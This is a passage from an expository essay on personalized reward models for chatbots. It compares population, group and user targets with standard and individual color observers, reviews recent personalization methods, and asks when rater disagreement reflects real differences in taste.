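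The model can also describe one real person if we fit the eight numbers to that person's matches, though this takes more work. In the experiment with the four-primary display, researchers estimated each person's cone sensitivities from five color matches and used them to predict that person's other judgments. The predictions were as good as or better than those of the 1964 standard observer and the 2006 model, a modest improvement for the extra work. Measuring someone's color-matching functions directly is so laborious that few studies have done it. *Inferring Human Observer Spectral Sensitivities from Video Game Data* (2020) proposes collecting the necessary information while people play a game, which would be easier for them.

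A profile is useful only if the person's matches are stable, and they seem to be. In the data that Asano and colleagues used to test their model, matches differed between people by an average of about 6.5 units on a common color scale, while one person's repeated matches varied by about 1.4. For unique green, the variation between people is much smaller relative to the variation within one person, so a profile of Zed's unique green would need more repeated measurements to be as reliable as a profile of Zed's matches.

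### Choosing between them

Which observer to use depends largely on whether people have to share the result. A carmaker who buys doors from one factory and bumpers from another needs both factories to work to the same numbers. The CIE says the purpose of standard functions is to let people compare values obtained at different times and places. For this, one slightly inaccurate table that everyone uses is better than several accurate ones. Some customers may still see a mismatch between the doors and bumpers, but the carmaker can mostly avoid this by requiring the same pigments in both, since surfaces with the same reflectance match for everyone.

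People in a cinema also have to share a picture. If the director and the person adjusting the colors belong to different types, no single adjustment will be best for both, and knowing their types only explains the disagreement. One can choose primaries that reduce it, as Korchagin and colleagues did, or decide whose color vision to prioritize. A headset has only one wearer, so it could use that person's profile. A chatbot is more like the headset, because it can give each user a different reply.

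Even with a single viewer, a profile may not be worth the trouble. Webster says this depends on how important it is to get the stimulus right for that person. The standard observer is probably fine for choosing curtains, but it isn't accurate enough for some motion experiments, where two colors have to be equally bright for the observer because even a small difference could reveal the movement. These experiments don't require a complete profile, though. The experimenter can alternate the two colors quickly and adjust one until the observer sees the least flicker.

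Types make sense between these extremes, when the standard observer is a poor fit for too many people and a quick test can assign each person to a type. If the test takes nearly as long as measuring a full profile, there is little reason to use a type instead.

Whether we choose a standard, categorical or individual observer, a real person's color matches can show that it doesn't fit them. If Zed's profile predicts that two lights will match, but Zed looks at them several times and always sees a difference, the profile is wrong about Zed, whatever the lights look like to Wy.

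## Reward models for a population, a group or a user

A chatbot developer chooses whose judgments define quality for the reward model, a choice like the one between a standard, a categorical and an individual observer. A *population target* uses the judgments of the whole pool of raters, a *group target* uses those of one subgroup, and a *user target* uses those of one person. Most reward models have a population target, so we first look at what such a model learns when its raters want different things.

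### What a pooled model learns

Suppose people ask a chatbot why their laptop is slow. Answer y1 is a technical diagnosis, y2 is a list of simple steps, and y3 gives simple steps with technical notes. Half the users are experts and half are beginners, and they value the answers as follows:

| Answer | Experts | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | −2 |
| y2 | −2 | 2 |
| y3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an expert chooses y3 over y1 with probability σ(1.5 − 2) = σ(−0.5), about 0.38, and a beginner does so with probability σ(1.5 + 2) = σ(3.5), about 0.97. In the pooled data, y3 beats y1 about 67 percent of the time, and by symmetry it beats y2 equally often. Users split evenly between y1 and y2. A model without information about who is judging can fit these rates exactly by giving y1 and y2 a score of 0 and y3 a score of ln(0.674/0.326), or about 0.73, which ranks y3 first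 even though no user does.

This is a good result if everyone has to get the same answer. Each user gets an answer worth 1.5 to them, only 0.5 less than their favorite. If everyone got y1 instead, each expert would gain 0.5 and each beginner would lose 3.5.

But the pooled scores don't show whether users want different things or just choose inconsistently, as with the three-to-one split over the necklace replies. On average, users value y3 at 1.5 more than y1, yet the fitted gap is only about half of that, because the model can represent a split between experts and beginners only as inconsistency. Telling the two apart matters because personalization could give every user here an extra 0.5, but would achieve nothing if they all had the same tastes.

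There may also be no compromise between users' preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A pooled model gives the two answers about the same score. The paper says this satisfies neither user, although whichever answer the chatbot gives will satisfy one of them by luck.

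A pooled model can also favor the majority more than the average value of the answers would justify. Suppose 85 percent of the users are experts, and the training data contain equal numbers of each comparison. Then y1 wins about 68.5 percent of its comparisons and y3 about 67.4 percent, so the fitted model ranks y1 first. But the average value of y1 is 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 1.5 that everyone gets from y3. (This assumes that we can compare values between people, which choices alone don't establish.) The ranking depends on how often each answer wins, and the strength of the beginners' dislike of y1 has little effect on that.

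Personalization risks misjudging the user. If the chatbot guesses that a user is an expert and gives them y1, they get 2 if the guess is right and −2 if it is wrong. If the guess is right with probability *p*, the expected value is 4*p* − 2, which exceeds the 1.5 from y3 only if *p* is above 0.875. A developer whose guesses are right 80 percent of the time should still give everyone the compromise, y3.

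### Adding the rater

To allow for different raters, we can add the rater *u* to the reward:

P(*u* prefers y1 to y2) = σ(r(x,y1,u) − r(x,y2,u))

If *u* is always the same, the reward model has a population target. If *u* stands for "expert" or "beginner", the target is a group, and if *u* stands for a single person, the target is a user. Users sometimes supply this information in the prompt *x*, for example by writing "I don't know much about computers", and then even an ordinary reward model can take it into account. Adding *u* helps with preferences that users don't state.

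The simplest way to use this formula would be to train a separate reward model for each person, but hardly anyone makes enough comparisons for that. The main designs therefore combine data from different people.

### A separate model for each group

One design sorts raters into groups and trains a reward model for each. Since nobody knows the groups in advance, the developer can find them and train the models together:

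1. Start with a few reward models that differ slightly.
2. Assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Train each model on the comparisons made by the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until few raters change groups.

The developer has to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but no single rater needs to supply enough data to train a model. A new user only needs to make enough choices to be placed in a group, and some choices are much more informative than others. A new user who prefers y1 to y2 is 98 percent likely to be an expert. One who prefers y3 to y1 is only 72 percent likely to be a beginner, so the chatbot should keep giving them y3. It would take three such choices in a row, on similar questions, to make y2 the better answer to give.

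Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a version of this on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of human judgments of Reddit post summaries. They learned a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 annotators, used these to split the annotators into two groups, and trained a model for each group. The group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent of choices correctly, compared with 52.1 percent for a pooled model and 50 percent for guessing. They call the work preliminary, and the gain is too small to show much, especially as they don't report how well the pooled model did on each group separately.

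Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, tested grouping people more thoroughly and found that it didn't help. He used *federated learning*, in which each person's data stay on their own device. The devices train copies of a model, and a central server averages the copies. Kim compared one shared model with three to five group models, then fine-tuned the result on each person's own comparisons. He did this for 34 real Reddit TL;DR annotators and for 40 simulated users, who belonged to four groups of ten with conflicting tastes, such as humorous answers at an elementary level or serious ones at a PhD level.

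Before fine-tuning, the shared model was right about half the time for the simulated users overall, but it scored over 60 percent for two of the groups and under 40 percent for the others. The group models started ahead, and did best when there were four of them, because they then matched the actual groups. With three, some groups had to share a model, and with five, one group was split up. But after about ten rounds of fine-tuning on each person's data, the shared model was ahead in all four groups. It also did better than models that had been given the correct groups from the start. For the real annotators, the shared model did better than the group models throughout.

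This suggests that a model trained on everyone's data learns things about good answers that help even people with opposite tastes, and that a little personal data can then correct its mistakes about taste. But Kim's real annotators made more than 4,000 comparisons each on average, and the simulated ones made 1,300. Group models may still be worthwhile for someone who has made only five comparisons.

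*P-GenRM* (2026) uses groups to help with new users. It turns descriptions of many users' preferences into lists of numbers, finds clusters among them, and takes the center of each cluster as a starting "prototype". The model can then draw on a prototype for a user who has given little feedback, even if the user doesn't fit it exactly.

### A hidden variable for each user

Another design represents a user by a *latent variable*, a short list of numbers that a model infers from the user's choices. One of the two earlier methods that led to the current ones is *distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2023. It predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. In the laptop example, it should give y3 a narrow range around 1.5 and y1 a wide range from −2 to 2. The developer can then see that people disagree about y1, but not which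 users like it.

Poddar and colleagues' *variational preference learning*, from 2024, tries to work that out:

1. An encoder reads a set of comparisons that one user has made.
2. It produces a probability distribution over the latent variable *z*, which is narrow if the choices point clearly to one kind of user.
3. The reward model scores answers using a value of *z* drawn from this distribution, so the score is r(x,y,z).
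4. Training adjusts both parts to predict the user's choices, with a penalty if the distribution strays far from a default.

The training data must identify the rater so that the encoder can group each person's choices together. When a new user labels some comparisons, the encoder infers *z* from them without any further training. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* infers each user's preferences from one set of comparisons and computes the personalized reward on another, so a model can't do well just by memorizing the choices in the first set.

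Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that the original encoder accepts only a fixed number of comparisons. If that number is 100, a user who has answered 20 must answer 80 more, or the developer must train another model.

The more serious problem is *posterior collapse*. The encoder starts to produce the same distribution for everyone, and the reward model stops using *z*. The result is a pooled model that still looks personalized. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) detects this by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with the opposite tastes, for whom the encoder should produce something quite different. In a working model, the average value of *z* changed sign, while in a collapsed model the difference between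 the two users shrank to zero during training. The paper proposes fixing the problem by building this comparison into the training.

Small amounts of data make these problems worse. According to *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), when each user has few comparisons, the estimates of *z* vary so much that training becomes unstable. The paper proposes basing a new user's default distribution on those of other users.

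### Weights on shared features

In the third design, everyone shares the same features and users differ only in how much they care about them:

r(x,y,u) = w_u·φ(x,y)

Here φ(x,y) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the answer and are usually computed by a language model, and w_u is a list of the user's weights, one for each feature. To get the score, we multiply each feature by its weight and add the results.

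The laptop example needs only two features. The first is how technical the answer is, with values of 2 for y1, −2 for y2 and 0 for y3. The second is how well it combines explanation with instructions, which is 1.5 for y3 and 0 for the others. Experts have weights of (1, 1) and beginners have weights of (−1, 1), which gives the values in the table. We can split these weights into an average of (0, 1), which ranks y3 first on its own, and a personal deviation of +1 or −1 on the first feature.

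The training data again usually need to identify the rater. But the features already exist, so to add a new user the developer has to estimate only a few weights rather than train a new reward model. Until the user has made some choices, the average weights are a reasonable guess.

If a user's weights can be negative, a single feature can represent two people who want opposite things. LoRe (Bose et al., 2025) requires each user's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1, so it needs a second feature that is the reverse of the first. The method in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane et al., 2026) allows negative weights. On artificial data with conflicting users, it predicted 89.0 percent of choices with one feature, while LoRe predicted 50.9 percent with one feature and 88.8 percent with two.

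Differences between users can help the developer learn the features. If everyone had the experts' weights of (1, 1), the developer could learn only the sum of the two features from their choices. That would be enough to predict what experts would choose, but not to tell whether they liked an answer because it was technical or because it was well organized, so the developer couldn't predict what a beginner would think of it. Adding some beginners solves this, because their choices depend on the difference between the features.

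Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem about *regret*, the value users lose over time when the chatbot doesn't choose the best answer for them. If the users' weights vary in every direction that could change which answer is best, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Kang argues that without enough variation, the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions.

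The first half of this is plausible, but the second is less clear. Kang also assumes that, in every model the learner considers, each user's best answer scores higher than every other answer by some minimum margin. With this assumption and some technical conditions, his theorem about learning from a fixed set of data guarantees fast learning without requiring diverse users. If two models give nearly the same scores, the margin ensures that they also rank the same answers first. So it is hard to see how a lack of diversity could do the damage Kang describes while his other assumptions hold.

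Kang tested the first half in a simulation with ten users and ten features. Regret leveled off well within the first 200,000 interactions, which is an average of 20,000 per user. A limit on total regret therefore does little for someone who stops using the chatbot after 50 questions.

### Learning from anonymous raters

Developers don't always know who made which comparison, perhaps because they removed names to protect the raters' privacy. Kalra and colleagues show how to find shared features without this information. Their raters compare *trajectories*, or sequences of movements, of simulated robots and vehicles instead of answers.

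1. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the chosen one's.
3. *Principal component analysis*, a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary, picks out a few directions among these differences. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since some raters may want more of something and others less.
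4. A new user makes some comparisons, and each direction gets more weight the better it predicts them.
5. The weighted directions form a reward, which the robot then learns to maximize.

This works because the anonymous choices still reflect the raters' disagreement. If some raters want the robot arm to go left and others want it to go right, the differences will be spread out along that line.

In one task, a simulated arm had four possible goals and each simulated user cared about only one. The anonymous method predicted 93.5 percent of users' choices, compared with 54.7 percent for a single reward model and 52.0 percent for variational preference learning. For users whose goal was missing from the training data, it predicted 94.3 percent of choices after 30 comparisons from the user.

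Results were worse for a simulated kitchen robot, which had to learn whether a user wanted it to open the microwave, move the kettle or do something else. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of choices predicted correctly, and the number after it is how often the trained robot did the task the user wanted.

| Possible tasks | Single reward model | Variational preference learning | New method, raters known | New method, raters anonymous |
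|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 / 27 | 50 / 36 | 100 / 83 | 90 / 33 |
| 3 | 53 / 18 | 51 / 13 | 84 / 80 | 83 / 24 |
| 4 | 55 / 0 | 52 / 10 | 78 / 66 | 72 / 5 |

With three tasks, the two versions of the new method predicted choices almost equally well, but the robot succeeded more than three times as often when the raters were known. So a reward model can accurately predict which of two trajectories a user will prefer and still work poorly for training. Each simulated user also wanted only one thing, which made them easier to tell apart than people who rate chatbots usually are.

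### Do personal weights help real users?

Eldagla and colleagues looked for personal preferences in the two main public datasets that record who made each judgment. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on prompts about values and other contested subjects. Community Alignment has 15,000 participants in five countries. The researchers fitted a set of average weights and each user's deviation from them, then set the deviations to zero to measure their effect.

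The personal deviations made almost no difference to the model's predictions. On a sample of 200 Community Alignment users, who had typically made 225 comparisons each, the full model predicted about 67 percent of choices, 3 points better than the general reward model it was based on. Removing the personal deviations changed this by less than a tenth of a point, so all of the improvement came from the average weights. The result was the same for users with more than 200 comparisons, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from the deviations in PRISM either.

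They also tried the method on 60 new people. With five comparisons from each person, fitting personal weights made the predictions 1.2 points worse than using the average. With up to 50 comparisons each, personal weights never did better than the average.

This negative result could mean that the method doesn't work, so the researchers checked whether it could find preferences they knew were there. They invented 60 users who often disagreed, and found that personal weights predicted 91 percent of their choices, while a single set of weights predicted 52 percent. They also added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54 to about 83 percent, with no more data per user than before.

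So the method can detect strong differences, but it may have missed weaker ones. It may also have missed differences that its features don't describe, because the features came from a reward model trained to predict general preferences. For example, if those features contained nothing about humor, no choice of weights could represent someone who likes jokes. People may still have lasting personal preferences, but the result is evidence against claims that a few dozen comparisons are enough to find them.

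The study also explains LoRe's earlier success. LoRe's published code stored the chosen answers as plain text but the rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. The reward model could therefore identify the chosen answer from the brackets alone, and it was about 98 percent accurate. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the format, accuracy fell to about 59 percent. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected their reported figures. Kang notes that the evidence for personalization was already mixed, since Rezk and colleagues found in 2025 that methods without it often did as well as personalized ones or better.

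The answers that people compare may be part of the problem, because raters can choose only between the answers in front of them. If a chatbot always produces y1 and y3, nobody can reveal a preference for y2, however many comparisons they make. The Community Alignment dataset was designed partly for this reason. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports experiments in which the usual ways of collecting comparisons fail to capture certain preferences. It adds that developers shouldn't necessarily satisfy every preference they can detect.

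### Testing with known requirements

Personalized RewardBench avoids some of these difficulties because Ma and colleagues knew what each user wanted when they built it. They gave a language model the user's requirements and had it write one answer that met them and one that didn't. Reward models designed for personalization did worse on these pairs than the best general models. Variational preference learning picked the right answer in 58 to 67 percent of pairs, depending on the subject, and PAL did no better than chance.

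Those methods learn about a user from several choices, but the benchmark has only one question for each user, so the researchers had to adapt them. The researchers also built the methods on a fairly small language model. The poor results show that the methods don't transfer easily to people with no history of comparisons, but not that they fail when such a history exists.

The benchmark does include another kind of history, ten of the user's earlier questions with some background. When Ma and colleagues gave this material directly to ordinary reward models, accuracy fell. The models hadn't been trained on such input, and knowing what someone asked before isn't the same as knowing what they want now. The researchers then trained another model to list, from the history, what the user would probably require from an answer. Giving the reward models this list restored their accuracy and often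 raised it above the original level. With the user's real requirements, accuracy was nearly perfect. So the models could judge whether an answer met a user's requirements, and the difficulty was finding out what those requirements were.

It is less certain that a good score on the benchmark leads to better answers. The researchers used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small chatbot. The rank correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, where 1 means identical rankings. These correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, a correlation has to be close to 0.9 before we can rule out chance with reasonable confidence.

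### How narrow a target can we estimate?

A user target fits a person better than a population target, but the developer has much less data to estimate it from. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose users differ in the weight they give to detail, with a variance of 0.25 around the population average, and that knowing a user's group removes half of this variance. Suppose also that each observation of a user's choices gives an estimate of their weight with an error variance of 4.

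Our expected squared error is 0.25 if we use the population average for everyone, 0.125 if we use the group average, and 4/*n* if we use only the user's own *n* observations. We can also combine the group average with the user's data, giving the data a weight of *n*/(*n* + 32).

| Observations of the user | Population average | Group average | User's data alone | Group and user combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
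| 5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With five observations, the user's own data are a much worse guide than the average of people who may be quite unlike them. The user's data become as good a guide as the population average at 16 observations, and as good as the group average at 32. The combination does best in every row, which is why so many of the designs above start from other people's preferences and gradually move away from them. But it requires us to know roughly how much users differ. If we overestimate this, we will rely too much on the user's own data and may do worse than the group average.

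The figures also depend on what users disagree about. If the variance between users were 0.025 instead of 0.25, an estimate from one user's data alone would need 160 observations to match the population average. This may partly explain why personal weights didn't help the people in Community Alignment, even those who had made more than 200 comparisons.

Experiments differ considerably in how much data they need from a new user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly, allows 50 comparisons from each new Reddit TL;DR user. That is a modest number for a paid annotator, but few people would answer 50 questions before using a chatbot. A developer could instead collect choices over several months of ordinary use, though this assumes that the user's preferences stay fairly stable over that time.

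Cohen's fine-grained colors are an extreme case of the same problem, since we almost never see the same one twice. If we defined quality as narrowly, as what a user wants from one request at one moment, each of the user's earlier choices would be about a different quality, and we would have no data to estimate this one.

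## Which rater disagreements resemble disagreement over unique green

Estimating what one user wants is worthwhile only if users really differ, and some people who disagree about an answer are mistaken. If two programmers disagree about whether a function works, one of them is wrong, but perhaps neither person is wrong when two people disagree about whether a reply is too long. The variation argument suggests a way to tell these cases apart, because its symmetry premise, that nothing makes Zed right rather than Wy, is plausible only once we have ruled out the ordinary ways one of them could be wrong.

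A difference between two raters supports a *relational target*, meaning quality for a rater or kind of rater, only if it meets five conditions:

1. **Stability.** Each rater would give much the same judgment on another day.
2. **Competence.** Both understand the question and can notice what matters to it.
3. **Good conditions.** Neither is tired, rushed or distracted.
4. **Information.** Both know the relevant facts.
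5. **No independent standard.** Nothing settles the matter as a ruler settles which of two sticks is longer.

Without stability, there may be no lasting difference to explain. If any other condition fails, we may have a reason to trust one rater over the other, or to trust neither. Wy and Zed meet all five conditions fairly well, although real people's choices of unique green vary a lot from day to day. Meeting the conditions doesn't prove that both raters are right. Byrne and Hilbert would say there may still be an undiscoverable fact about which one is right, but a developer can't train a model on such a fact.

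### Do raters agree with themselves?

Developers seldom ask the same person to judge the same pair of answers twice, so we can rarely check whether a rater's preferences are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test. People compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time. This rose to 74 percent when they had first called a reply much better and fell to 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

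Suppose that each person has a settled preference about every pair and reports it 80 percent of the time. Someone who judges the same pair twice will then make the same choice both times in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate will also agree only 68 percent of the time, so they will disagree about almost a third of the pairs. This calculation ignores the option of calling the replies about the same, and ten people are a small sample. Still, a developer who sees two users disagree this often has no evidence yet that their tastes differ.

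People seem steadier about some other questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the considerations on each side were evenly balanced.

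The disagreement most like that over unique green appears in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet they agreed only moderately with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. A one-point shift is quite large on a five-point scale, but these raters seem to have differed from one another in a lasting way.

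Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference. One person in PRISM gave the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's friendly greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Survey researchers call such responses *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion but feel they should give one. Ghafouri and colleagues put 25 of 44 repeated ratings in this category. They had selected the 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't infer how common non-attitudes are. But a reward model fitted to the greeting scores would not capture any preference of that rater's.

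Developers could check for this by having annotators label a few items twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends comparing each annotator's two labels, since differences between people can't affect the result.

Stability alone doesn't make a disagreement resemble the one over unique green, because one rater may be wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two annotators who judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One says "true" both times and the other says "false" both times. Their disagreement is perfectly stable, but the second annotator is wrong. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) similarly reports that language models repeated their own labels more exactly than people did, but warns that the models may have been repeating the same bias.

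### Strict raters

Some stable differences between raters are only differences in strictness. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored proposals from teams, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. But their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they partly agreed about which teams had done better.

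If one user scores every reply two points lower than another user, the same reply is still best for both. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for this, since its predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. For ratings, *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a model that estimates each rater's severity separately, so that a comment doesn't seem more hateful just because a severe rater judged it. Neither method needs a relational target. Wy and Zed disagree in a different way, because they put the lights of 500 and 510 nanometers in a different order.

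### Code and medicine

Suppose a chatbot writes a function to average a list of numbers, and two programmers disagree about whether it is correct. One has noticed that it divides by zero when the list is empty. The other is equally skilled but didn't think of empty lists. They have an independent standard, since they can run the function on an empty list and see it crash. If the request didn't say what should happen with an empty list, they may be disagreeing about what the user wanted, and they can ask the user. Either way, there is no reason to say that the code is correct for one programmer and incorrect for the other.

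Medical claims are similar in principle, but the evidence is harder to get. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on whether chatbots' replies to health questions met certain criteria. At least two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

The general leniency of individual doctors accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in their judgments, and the choice of criterion for 15.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 percent to doctors' disagreement over particular cases and to their inconsistency. This seems too high, because their model has no term for differences between replies, some of which do meet a criterion that others fail. The variance within a case is half the rate at which two doctors differ about it, or about 0.11 out of a total of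 0.18. So disagreement still makes up most of the variance, roughly 60 percent.

We can't tell how much of this disagreement is stable, because no doctor judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. Disagreement between two pathologists about such a biopsy is therefore poor evidence that they have different settled views.

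A lack of information explains some of the disagreement in HealthBench. Other doctors had marked which questions left out context or were ambiguous, and which involved real medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases with missing or ambiguous information, 13.4 percent where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2 percent with no uncertainty. These categories explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, but the results suggest that when graders disagree, a chatbot's developer should first check whether they had enough information.

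Experts can also disagree consistently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated chatbots' replies. Rater A scored replies higher than rater C in 52 percent of comparisons and lower in 15 percent. On how well the replies maintained boundaries, C gave 332 of 360 replies a score of 2, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. The study attributes this to different clinical frameworks. Both experts may be competent and consistent, but research could still show which replies help patients. Even if it couldn't, quality that depends on the expert doesn't necessarily depend on the patient, and a developer would have no reason to give one patient A's idea of good care and another patient C's.

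### Length, tone and jokes

The two users who disagreed about the 356-word necklace reply are much more like Wy and Zed. Both understood the reply and had all the relevant facts, and measuring its length would not show whether it was too long. If each user judged similar replies the same way on other days, their disagreement would meet all five conditions.

Other things can easily be mistaken for a taste in length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "verbosity bias" among the common errors in preference data, since longer answers look more helpful. A hurried annotator may choose a long reply that they would never have read to the end. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) discusses the effect of forcing raters to choose. If both users would be happy with either reply but have to pick one, they may pick differently without disagreeing about anything.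 A developer could avoid this by letting them say that either would do.

Preferences about tone vary with the occasion as well as the person. Someone may want a cautious answer about medication but find the same caution irritating in casual conversation. Their ratings are stable if we specify the circumstances, but can look inconsistent if the developer records only the user's name and the score. Cohen similarly says a chip can be one color for Zed at noon and another at dusk.

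Humor is probably the closest case. To judge a joke, Pam and Sam must both know the language and recognize the joke's references, and neither should be in an unusually bad mood. Once these conditions are met, nothing else seems to make Pam right to laugh and Sam wrong not to. Stability is harder to test than it is with color. We can show Zed the same chip every day for a week, but a joke is usually less funny the second time, so a change in Pam's rating may show only that she remembers the punch line. Testing her on several jokes of the same type would be better, but we would have to decide which jokes are of the same type, and Pam and Sam may disagree about that too.

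### Offensiveness

People who call a comment offensive may mean that it offends them, or that nobody should have said it. The first claim is plainly relative to the person making it, but the second is a moral claim, and many people think the truth of moral claims doesn't depend on who makes them. An annotator rating offensiveness from 1 to 5 may not distinguish between the two.

Some disagreement about such matters is unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The dataset contains three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but in 17 percent of cases they differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls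 and 0 to a reworded version of it.

These inconsistencies may not average out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. The scale could explain part of this, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

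*Who and What?* (2026) tested many characteristics of raters as predictors of how toxic they would find a comment, using three different splits of the data. The only characteristics that predicted the ratings in all three were attitudes to the particular comment, namely whether the rater was fine with seeing it and whether they thought it should be removed. Demographic characteristics did not predict the ratings consistently, although some of the raters' experiences mattered in combination with their attitudes. The finding about attitudes is not very informative, because wanting a comment removed is close to finding it toxic. But the results suggest that demographic characteristics such as age or gender, which developers often think of first when they want a group target, would be a poor substitute for asking the person.

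Raters can still have lasting tendencies that don't follow demographic lines. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reanalyzed DICES, in which a deliberately diverse pool of people judged the safety of conversations with chatbots. By one measure, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 when the analysis didn't account for who gave each rating and 100 when it did. We would expect this increase if raters' tendencies persist across conversations, because two ratings from the same person would then provide less independent evidence than one rating from each of two people.

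So a user target makes sense for judging whether a joke will offend the person who asked for it, if that person's reactions are fairly stable. It makes less sense for deciding whether a platform should allow the joke, because the platform has to make one decision for everyone, and those who object may have a moral argument that the others haven't considered.

### Two kinds of quality in one answer

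Most answers have both relational and non-relational qualities. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. One reply is accurate but long and dry, and the other is short and friendly but gives a time that is much too long. This user likes short replies:

| | Accuracy | Fit with this user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, accurate reply | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Short, inaccurate reply | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

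If the developer keeps only the average, the two replies count as equally good for this user, although one could make the user ill. The user's own choices may be even more misleading. They might choose the short reply because they prefer brevity to accuracy or because they didn't notice the error, and a personalized reward model can't distinguish the two. It would be safer to score accuracy the same way for everyone and personalize only the fit.

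The human checks of Personalized RewardBench suggest that people can partly separate these qualities. Answers written to ignore a user's requirements scored much lower than the others on those requirements, but only 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on accuracy. They scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, a larger gap than for accuracy in all three subject areas. Ma and colleagues count helpfulness as a general quality, but these figures suggest that it depends partly on the user, though the answers that ignored the requirements may also have been a little less useful to anyone.

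Annotators can disagree because they interpret the word "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal that they are answering different questions. Wy and Zed would be doing the same if they saw the same color but had different standards for what counts as having no yellow in it. A developer should reword the question before concluding that the two annotators need different reward models.

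### Error or information?

Machine learning researchers have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label, and that disagreement is *label noise*. If the errors are independent, averaging removes most of them. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a more refined method that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together. Annotators who often disagree with the current consensus get less weight, which changes the consensus, and the calculation repeats until the estimates stabilize.

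This method is sensible for questions about vitamin D, at least when most annotators know the answer. For jokes, it would treat an unusual sense of humor as unreliability. It also works badly when people make the same mistake for the same reason. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for study usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, but don't record how long the rater had been working or what they had just read. If many raters get tired toward the end of a shift and start choosing whichever answer is easier to read, collecting more of their choices won't help.

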